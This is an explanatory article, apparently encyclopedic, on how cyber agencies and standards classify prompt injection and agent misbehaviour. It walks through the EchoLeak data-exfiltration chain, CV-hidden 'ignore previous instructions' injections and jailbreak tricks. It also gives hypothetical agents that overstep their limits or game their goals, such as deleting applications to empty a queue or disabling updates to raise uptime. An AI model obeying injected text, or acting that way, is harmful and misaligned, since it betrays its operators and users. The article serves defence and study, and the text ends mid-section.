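# How cyber agencies classify prompt injection and model misbehaviour as security problems

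## Prompt injection, misalignment and the agencies that issue cyber guidance

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them instead of the developer's or user's. National cyber-defence agencies, which advise companies and public services on protecting their computers, first described prompt injection as a new kind of software flaw. They later described it as a weakness of language models that may never go away. In 2026 some of them also began to warn about models that do damage with no attacker involved, a problem AI researchers call misalignment.

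The subject therefore combines two fields with different approaches. Security engineers usually start by asking who might attack a system and how to stop them, while misalignment researchers ask what a model will do with the goal it has and whether people will like the result.

### How a model receives instructions and acts on them

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It calculates which token is likely to come next in a sequence, adds one to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Any information the model needs for the task has to be in that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the sequence as one continuous stream containing the developer's system instructions, the user's requests, the earlier conversation, content from outside and the model's own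 reasoning.

Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each stretch of text as system instructions, a user's message, the model's own output or material fetched by a tool. Each label stands for a level of privilege, or how much authority the text should have. System instructions outrank the user's messages. The model should use a web page fetched by a tool only as information and not follow instructions in it. Ye and colleagues describe these boundaries as the intended defence against prompt injection.

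That defence depends on the model giving the labels proper weight, because instructions have no separate channel. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who controls some of the data can use it to steer the system, because these models combine the data and instruction channels.

On its own, a model only produces text. An AI agent is a system in which the model also chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, code execution or payments. NIST describes the mechanism as a loop. In an agent that sorts job applications, it would run like this:

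1. The surrounding software sends the model a sequence of tokens with the company's instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of a new CV.
2. The model produces text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, for instance the tool for sending interview invitations and the number of one application.
3. Ordinary program code reads that output and makes the call, so an email goes out.
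4. The code adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished.

The model's text takes effect when the code makes the call. Unless the designers have added an approval step, nobody reviews the call first, and the code will carry out any action the agent's account is permitted to take.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued by six government agencies in 2026, describes several features that set agents apart from chatbots. An agent can start work when a preset condition occurs, without a request from a person. It can keep a memory between tasks, make long-term plans and create further agents to handle parts of the job. Its designers often give it an underspecified goal, such as minimising a server's downtime, which is easy to measure but leaves out most of what the server's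 owner cares about.

### One recruitment agent, three failures

Suppose the company gives its recruitment agent access to the applications inbox, the applicant database and an email account. It tells the agent to score every CV against the job requirements, invite the strong candidates and reduce the queue of waiting applications to zero.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) by technical director David C, gives the example of a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV using white text on a white background. The instruction is for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader wouldn't notice it, but the program that extracts the text passes it to the model with the rest of the CV. The model then calls the invitation tool.

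Suppose the CVs contain no malicious instructions, but an employee from another department asks the agent to withdraw the application of someone he dislikes. He can chat with the agent but has no say in hiring. The database would block the change if he tried to make it himself, but the agent's account has permission, so the application is withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using them on behalf of a person who lacks them.

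The last failure happens without interference from an outsider or a colleague. The agent's target is an empty queue, but applications arrive faster than it can score them. It has a tool that deletes records, so it deletes the waiting applications and succeeds by the only measure the company supplied. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart.

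In each case the company's logs would record an authorised agent making a valid call to one of its tools. That is a reason to treat the failures as one kind of problem, which the same engineers could tackle with the same controls. But the hidden text and the improper request each came from a person whom the company can identify and block, and each involved text that a filter might catch. The deleted applications involved no such person or text, only the company's own target. The agencies have changed their view over time on whether these are one kind of problem or several.

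### What the terms cover

The hidden line in the CV is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the system and instead plants instructions in content that the system later reads, such as a CV, an email or a web page. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. NIST defines this as a user supplying instructions that are combined with higher-trust instructions from the application's designer and work against them. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection, rather than the attacker.

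The employee's request is harder to classify. If the company had told the model to accept changes only from the hiring team, and he persuaded it to ignore that rule, he carried out a direct prompt injection. If the instructions didn't restrict who could make changes, the model did what a user asked, and the fault lies in how the company set up the permissions.

NIST sorts the damage an indirect injection can do into three groups, all of which could apply to the recruitment agent. A planted instruction can make the service less available, for example by telling the model that it may not use its search tool. It can corrupt the output, so that the model summarises a CV falsely. Or it can breach privacy by having the agent forward other applicants' emails to an outside address. NIST also describes a message that spreads like a computer worm by making an email assistant send similar messages to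 everyone in the user's contact list. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, named indirect prompt injection when Grant Powell of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, asked her which risks worry specialists.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, such as a rule against explaining how to make a weapon. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no such rules. Others put the request into a code such as Base64, which the model can decode but its safety training may not have covered. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually wants to override the model's built-in restrictions, whereas in a prompt injection the target is the instructions for a particular task. The categories overlap in practice, since a malicious web page can also contain a jailbreak.

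Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Specification gaming is one form. In the recruitment example, the model pursued the company's own aim by unwanted means. A model that pursued an aim nobody had given it would be more seriously misaligned. Neither term implies that the model has wishes in the human sense.

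Security engineers' older terms for system weaknesses fit these cases unevenly. NIST's glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". A model that follows hidden text in a CV clearly has such a weakness. The case of the deleted applications meets the definition only if a badly chosen target can count as a threat source, although the word "triggered" may cover some accidents.

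The term *attack surface* is even harder to apply to misalignment. NIST's glossary limits it to the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For the recruitment agent, that includes the chat window and the inbox, which anyone can write to. It excludes the instruction to empty the queue, because no attacker touches it. To cover misalignment, the term would have to include every point at which anything, hostile or not, can make the system do harm.

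Least privilege, the principle of giving a user, program or agent only the access its task needs, applies to AI agents without modification. NIST's glossary entry for *least privilege* already extends it to processes that act on behalf of users. The recruitment agent needs to read CVs, record scores and send invitations, but it does not need to delete anything. Without the delete permission, it could not have emptied the queue in that way, whatever caused the bad output. It also could not have deleted a record at a colleague's request.

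The same measure does not stop the candidate with the hidden text, because inviting people to interviews is the agent's job. NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. Here it is the chance that a planted instruction still gets an unsuitable person an interview, and the company has to decide whether to accept it. Kate told Powell that designers should build systems so that when something fails, "deliberately or accidentally", the impact stays contained. That principle applies to all three failures.

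### Who issues the guidance

Eight agencies matter most for this history.

| Agency | Country | Role |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK | Part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ; national technical authority for cyber security; advises organisations and helps them respond to incidents |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | US | Civilian agency; protects federal civilian networks and supports operators of critical infrastructure |
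| National Security Agency (NSA) | US | Signals-intelligence agency; also protects military and classified systems |
| Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) | Australia | Cyber-defence arm of the signals-intelligence agency |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) | Canada | National cyber-defence authority within the signals-intelligence agency |
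| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | New Zealand | National cyber-defence authority within the signals-intelligence agency |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Germany | Civilian federal authority for IT security |
| National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | France | National cyber-defence authority, under the prime minister |

The six British, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of those countries, and all co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Most of the agencies in the table are signals-intelligence agencies or parts of one. They usually deal with hostile states and criminals, which may help explain why their early advice on AI assumed an attacker.

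The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a different job from the cyber agencies. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies the risks of the most advanced models. Kate told Powell that government responsibility for AI safety testing lies largely with AISI. The NCSC works with it where their roles overlap, chiefly on models with strong hacking skills and on how well a model's safeguards hold up.

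Its American counterpart, which is part of NIST, has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier publications bear the name CAISI. It tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and relies on voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models.

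The two institutes' tests provide evidence about how models behave, but neither institute is a cyber-defence authority. The agencies in the table tell organisations how to protect their systems.

Most of what those agencies have issued on AI is non-binding advice. In *Careful adoption*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A company that puts an agent in charge of its payroll does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice.

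## 2022 to 2025: the first official warnings, taxonomies and standards

The people who first reported prompt injection, in 2022, compared it to attacks that software developers had already learned to prevent. Government agencies issued warnings in 2023, and by 2025 most of the lists that security engineers use to record flaws and attacks included prompt injection. The lists differ on where the fault lies, and few of them cover damage that no attacker caused.

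### The name and the SQL comparison

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) is one of the earliest reports of prompt injection. Staff at Preamble, an AI security company, were testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on simple classification tasks. They found that a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions could dictate how it labelled a sentence. Preamble emailed OpenAI about the attack on 3 May 2022 and made its account public on 22 September. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh recalls that his patent application called the attack "command injection", after an older attack in which someone slips commands into the data a program receives. Preamble sells protection against prompt injection and so has an interest in being seen as its discoverer,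 but it has published its dated email to OpenAI.

McHugh argues that the models' training created the flaw. The first versions of GPT-3 only continued a text, so there were no rules for an attacker to override. In January 2022 OpenAI released its InstructGPT models, trained with human feedback to do what users ask, and acknowledged that this might make them easier to misuse. If McHugh is right, prompt injection exploits the same instruction-following that makes the models useful, which would make it hard to remove. Preamble proposed marking tokens as trusted or untrusted, which is similar to the role tags that developers now use.

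The software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, using examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick.

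Willison saw a parallel with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. If a program builds a command by joining its own text to a username that a visitor has typed, the visitor can type a quotation mark to end the username early and then add another command, such as one that deletes the table of users. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so the database never reads the username as a command. Software built on GPT-3 also joined the developer's instructions to the user's text, and Willison hoped that OpenAI would offer a similar way to separate them.

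Willison soon had reasons to doubt that separating instructions from input would work. One OpenAI model already accepted them in separate fields, and attackers could still inject instructions through the input. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, but Brian Mastenbrook found a text that seemed to get round them. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat this attack reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with current language models. He had correctly traced both attacks to the mixing of instructions and data, but he no longer expected the SQL comparison to lead to a fix.

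### Attacks through other people's content

In most early examples, the attacker typed directly into the system and the damage was small. For instance, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot posted absurd threats on request. In February 2023, as companies were connecting chatbots to search engines and email, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and showed that an attacker did not need any access to the system.

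The researchers attacked two commercial products, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat and the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot. They also built their own chat application on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading web pages, handling email and storing notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. To attack Bing Chat, they hid instructions in a web page's code and opened the page next to the chatbot, which could read it.

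In one test, the hidden instructions directed Bing Chat to find out the user's name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. The chatbot asked a user posing as a journalist about his work and whether he wrote under his own name, then offered him a link with the name encoded in it. Microsoft's filter ended a chat when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, but it did not catch the same kind of jailbreak when it came through a web page.

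The model in the experimental application forwarded a malicious email to everyone in the address book and fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. In another test, it saved part of the attack in its notes. After a restart, the attack took effect again when the user asked the model to read those notes. The attack on GitHub Copilot was much weaker, working in small examples but losing most of its effect inside larger programs.

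Greshake and colleagues demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not report how often the attacks succeeded. They took their categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and intrusion, from existing lists of cyber threats. They compared a model that processes untrusted text to a computer that runs a stranger's code. They also noted that pages with no malicious purpose had already provoked hostile replies from chatbots, but their own study was about deliberate attacks.

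### The agencies' first warnings

The paper helped to prompt a position paper on language models from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), according to CISPA, the German research centre where several of the paper's authors worked. CISPA also said that the researchers had told OpenAI and Microsoft about the flaws, and that these were too complex to fix fully at that stage.

On 18 July 2023 BSI followed up with a formal cyber-security warning, published in English as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). BSI explains that human language can both convey information and give orders, and that this ambiguity carries over to language models. It calls this "an intrinsic weakness of the current technology" and concludes that such attacks are fundamentally difficult to prevent. BSI had reproduced some of the published attacks itself, and knew of no reliable protection that did not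 also significantly limit what the system could do.

BSI's advice was to limit the possible damage. Developers should:

- keep the model away from untrusted sources where they can
- give it only the actions its task requires
- make those actions reversible, or run them in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach
- have a person approve critical actions.

BSI's second reason for human approval was that language models can make wrong decisions "even in the absence of attacks". It noted, however, that a manipulated chatbot might persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

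The NCSC published two blog posts on the subject on 30 August 2023. In one, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C gave the example of a bank with an AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in its reference line. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads the reference and sends her money to the attacker. David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that there were no surefire protections. He therefore advised organisations to design their systems so that they could accept the worst outcome of anything the assistant was allowed to do.

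The other post, Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, defined prompt injection more narrowly, as something a user does, which leaves out the innocent bank customer. His main example was MathGPT, a service that turned mathematical questions into program code and ran it. A researcher used this to get into the system hosting the service and extract a secret key. Martin R recommended placing a rules-based system on top of the model to stop it from taking damaging actions even when prompted to. This is a deterministic safeguard, a control that ordinary code enforces and the model's output cannot override.

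The security firm ThreatDown covered the warning under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. Neither NCSC post contains that phrase. David C mentioned SQL injection only as an example of a well-understood problem that had become less common. The NCSC was therefore not reversing a position from these posts when it rejected the comparison in December 2025.

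The two agencies' views also changed less after 2023 than it might seem, because both had already raised the idea that the flaw could be permanent. BSI called prompt injection both a new class of vulnerability and an intrinsic weakness in the same document. Six weeks later, the NCSC raised the possibility that it was inherent. Both already based their advice on the assumption that some attacks would succeed.

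That assumption is harder to find in the first large international document. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* appeared in November 2023 with the backing of 23 organisations from 18 countries, including all eight agencies in the table above. The guidelines cover every type of machine learning. They give prompt injection and the corruption of training data as two examples of adversarial machine learning, in which attackers exploit weaknesses in systems that learn from data to cause unintended behaviour.

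Several of the guidelines' recommendations would also help when there is no attacker. These include restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, adding external fail-safes if necessary, applying least privilege, and considering what would happen if a component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". But the guidelines exclude safety tests from their scope and recommend only security tests before release. Their reading list includes a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic AI risks, but the recommendations don't cover that subject.

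### EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

The guidelines also asked developers to publish bulletins about flaws and identify them in the standard way, which is routine for conventional bugs. Engineers applied the same routine to a language model in the case of an attack called EchoLeak.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material, adds what it finds to the prompt and has a language model write the answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can talk to Copilot, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs used an email to get data out:

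1. They wrote the malicious instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's classifier, a program that screens text for prompt injections, let the email through.
2. They covered many everyday office topics in the email, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an ordinary question.
3. The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
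4. They had the model present the address as an image, which the browser loads without a click. A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, so they routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that would pass it on to the attacker.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question. Ravia argued that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft reported that the attack had affected no customers, so EchoLeak was a working demonstration on a live product rather than a known theft.

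### How the classification systems record it

Security engineers would look up EchoLeak in several places. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each flaw in a product a number. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and means. The European standards body ETSI sets requirements for the people who build and run AI systems.

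| System | What it records | EchoLeak's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | Main risks for developers | LLM01, prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | AML.T0051, LLM prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Attackers' goals and means | Indirect prompt injection that breaches privacy |
| CWE, version 4.19.1 | Types of weakness | CWE-74, injection |
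| CVE | Individual flaws in products | CVE-2025-32711 |
| ETSI EN 304 223, version 2.1.1 | Requirements for developers and operators | No entry, since it does not list attacks |

Ravia chose the OWASP entry, and Microsoft supplied the CWE and CVE entries. The ATLAS and NIST entries follow from those systems' definitions.

Ravia wanted a narrower category than the OWASP label, and noted that the attack also fitted two other items on the OWASP list. He called his category an LLM scope violation, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In EchoLeak the model was a confused deputy because it used its own access to the company's files to follow instructions in an email from outside.

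Ravia supported his case with the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the part of memory called the stack, they could develop a defence for that case, which places a known value in the stack and checks whether it has changed. But that check relies on the stack's fixed layout, and a model's context is ordinary language with no equivalent place to put the value. A more precise name may help engineers describe the attack without giving them a comparable defence. Aim Labs had developed a product to block scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in the new category.

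The EchoLeak attack also depended on more than an AI flaw. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, matches each step to OWASP's list of risks for language models, its older list for web applications and a NIST catalogue of security controls. The mishandled links and the permissive browser rule are familiar web-security problems that are not specific to AI.

### Which type of weakness

The search for a suitable category is easiest to follow in the CWE, which has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since at least February 2025. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a February 2025 flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion, and GitLab fixed it in new versions of its software.

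MITRE's *CWE-1427* is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralising input here means making it harmless before another component interprets it. In SQL, for example, a developer can escape a quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. The definition in *CWE-1427* accordingly places the fault in how a product constructs its prompts, which causes the model to confuse users' input with the developer's directions.

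This is harder to accept given MITRE's longer description, reproduced in Inventive HQ's *CWE-1427*, which says that attackers can insert instructions in plain human language and that models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate. If so, there is no particular character to neutralise, and a developer could construct the prompt carefully and still have the weakness. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, lists none for this entry, but the page is experimental, so this may mean that nobody has filled it in.

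Microsoft filed EchoLeak in June 2025 under CWE-77, command injection, rather than CWE-1427. McHugh had made the same comparison to command injection in 2022. According to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the label changed on 20 February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader category that covers all kinds of injection. CWE-74 refers to "special elements" that a product fails to neutralise, but Aim Labs' email got past the classifier because its instructions looked like ordinary office prose.

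Because of these choices, a researcher who counted prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak. *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another Copilot flaw, published in October, with the same severity score and the label CWE-77. The description mentions command injection but does not specify whether the commands were addressed to a language model. *Prompt Injection*, a guide that matches entries across classification systems, links the attack to six CWE numbers, which do not include CWE-74.

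### What the fix repaired

A CVE entry gives customers, suppliers and security teams a single number for a flaw, so they can check whether they have the affected product and whether a fix exists. Large companies such as Microsoft assign the numbers for their own products.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the full record for EchoLeak, shows that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and NIST gave it 7.5. Both agreed that an attack was easy, worked over a network, needed no account or action by the user, and exposed confidential data. Microsoft's score was higher because it also counted effects beyond the flawed component and some damage to the integrity of data, while NIST counted neither. The two organisations therefore disagreed about where the flawed component ended, which is hard to determine when one model reads from an entire company's files.

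Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The CVE record does not describe the fix. Microsoft could have broken the attack chain at several points, for example by recognising the alternative links or by stopping the Teams service from passing requests to outside addresses. None of these changes would require a different language model.

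If the link filter works, an attacker cannot use a malicious email to steal a company's secrets by that route, even if the email completely misleads the model. But the model can still follow instructions in an email. It might give a false summary or recommend a fraudulent supplier, and a new route out of the system would make theft possible again. The record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but not the OpenAI model inside it, so another company that used the same model would find no entry for its own product. Ravia warned that other applications shared the design flaws behind the attack. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

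A more recent entry in the *Common Weakness Enumeration* of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns Kiro Web, a programming service from Amazon Web Services. An outsider could run commands in a subscriber's online workspace through text that the agent repeated back to the user. The entry names five models with which this could happen, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, which suggests that the choice of model affected the risk. But the flaw was in versions of Kiro Web from before 30 October 2026, and Amazon addressed it in its own service. The entry contains no recommendation to change the models.

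### From a list of flaws to a set of requirements

The UK government set out what developers should do instead of cataloguing what can go wrong. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. A technical specification needs only ETSI's own approval, but a European Standard also has to pass a vote of national standards organisations, which then adopt it in their countries.

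The requirements include assessing threats, testing systems before release, monitoring their behaviour and giving them only the permissions they need on other systems. The NCSC later arranged its advice on prompt injection to match TS 104 223, which lets developers connect that advice with a formal standard.

Whether Copilot met the standard in the EchoLeak case depends on interpretation. Copilot's purpose is to search an employee's email, files and chats, so it arguably had only the permissions it needed. A stricter reading would require Microsoft to limit what Copilot could do after reading an email from outside the company. The standard leaves that decision to the developer's risk assessment. If Ravia was right that customers could not have prevented the attack, only Microsoft could have made that decision.

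### Reporting a way round a model's safeguards

All these systems deal mainly with products and the attacks on them. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI considered, in a blog post called *From bugs to bypasses*, whether similar methods could work for a model's own behaviour. The post is about safeguard bypasses, a term that covers most jailbreaks.

Software companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws privately and allow time for a repair, and some pay for the reports through bug bounties. The two organisations thought similar programmes for safeguard bypasses, which some AI companies had already started, could help companies find weaknesses after release and encourage researchers to report them responsibly. The post recommended that companies first look for weaknesses themselves, define clearly which bypasses they want to hear about, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.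 It did not present such programmes as a substitute for building good safeguards.

Reported problems are harder to reproduce in a model than in ordinary software. Because its output is partly random, a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A developer can also block the exact wording in a report and miss a paraphrase. To judge whether a repair has succeeded, the developer may need to know how often the reported method works and on how many kinds of request, but a conventional CVE record has no field for that information.

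The post still extended vulnerability reporting to faults in a model's behaviour. A bypass can count as a reportable problem even if the surrounding code works as intended. But a bypass requires someone trying to get past the safeguards, so a model that caused damage while carrying out an ordinary request would not fit the description.

### Harm with no attacker

The recruitment agent that deleted its waiting applications is a useful test of these systems.

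ATLAS doesn't cover this case because it records what adversaries do. NIST's AI 100-2 also excludes it because every category begins with an attacker's goal. NIST deliberately addresses the wider risks of AI to people and society in a separate document, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, but that is a guide to managing risk and has no catalogue in which an engineer could record the incident.

The deletion would also be unlikely to receive a CVE number. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The deletion harmed the availability of the applications, and if a candidate could provoke it, for instance by flooding the inbox, the company might have a vulnerability to report. If nobody could exploit the agent's poor use of its permissions, the definition would not be met.

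The CWE offers a better match in CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", which covers products that act on a model's output without checking it properly. The recruitment software passed the delete command straight to the database. It would have had this weakness whether the command came from a hidden instruction in a CV or from the badly chosen target. CWE-1427 does not apply to the badly chosen target, because it concerns outside data that the model mistakes for instructions.

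The Code of Practice and the ETSI standards can also apply to the incident, although their subject is cyber security. Under them, developers must prepare for unexpected inputs and system failures as well as attacks, and operators should watch for unexpected behaviour. An operator who followed them might have noticed the first deletions. However, neither the Code nor the standards call for testing whether an agent will pursue a target by unacceptable means.

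OWASP comes closest to describing what went wrong. Its 2025 list includes "Excessive Agency", which covers systems that can do damage when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the malfunction. OWASP attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. For the recruitment agent, the flaw would be the delete tool. The company could remove the tool without finding out why the model had used it or whether the model would try something similar with its other tools.

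## 2024 to 2026: attempts to make models resist prompt injection

Even without its delete tool, the recruitment agent can send interview invitations, so the company would like a model that reads the hidden line in a CV but doesn't obey it. Since 2024, developers have tried to achieve this by marking outside text as data, training models to rank the sources of their instructions, and adding filters that look for attacks. These measures stop most attacks their designers knew about. They have worked much less well against attackers who study a defence and keep adjusting their attacks, although even those attackers need more effort to succeed against the newest models.

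### Marking outside text as data

Microsoft researchers proposed a defence that leaves the model itself unchanged. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, had the application alter any outside text before the model read it. The developer's instructions then told the model how to recognise the altered text and never to obey it. They tried three versions:

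- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so a line in a CV might read "five^years^of^experience".
- Encoding turns the whole document into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

They tested these on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with one particular word. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, the rate was between 50% and 60%. Delimiting roughly halved it, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not make the model worse at ordinary language tasks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo often decoded the text badly. The stronger GPT-4 decoded it well enough.

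All the attacks were variations on one simple trick, and none tried to defeat the marking. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the developer's instructions could add their own delimiters. Google later tried a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack text, and would probably work poorly in some languages. If so, the markers did not give the model a general way to tell data from instructions.

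Hines and colleagues also described accidental injections, in which there is no attacker but a model acts on instructions written for a human reader. For example, a model might read an email asking staff to forward a form and then forward the form. Marking the email as data might prevent this mistake too.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers tried to change the model's own behaviour. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models gave the developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority, as if every program on a computer ran with full control of the machine. They wanted models to rank instructions by role tag, with the developer's system message at the top and text from tools at the bottom, and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should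 answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should not obey a customer's order to sell a car for one dollar.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. To get realistic attacks on web searches, they trained a second model to write injections and rewarded it for confusing the first.

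Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one that had not seen these examples. Resistance improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, including jailbreaks, so the model had learned more than how to resist known attacks. However, it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

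Wallace and colleagues also made the problem easier by treating every instruction on a web page as illegitimate. A recruitment agent can't do that, because an applicant may legitimately ask the company in a covering letter to use a new address or avoid a certain interview date. A model that ignored all such requests would be safer but much less useful, a trade-off the researchers acknowledged.

Later researchers have refined the method. *SecOPD* (2026) describes training a model on data with simulated attacks inserted, so that it learns to respond as it would to the clean version. The training applies to every token the model generates, including its reasoning. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts instructions into five ranks and treats violations of the top-ranked ones as more severe. NIST's January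 2026 request for information in the Federal Register lists least privilege among established security practices and instruction hierarchy among novel ones.

### Filters and other detectors

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that screens text for attacks. The Microsoft classifier that failed to block the EchoLeak email is one example. Developers train a filter on harmless text and known attacks, then use it to check the main model's input or output. If the filter flags the text, the system withholds it and gives a stock refusal.

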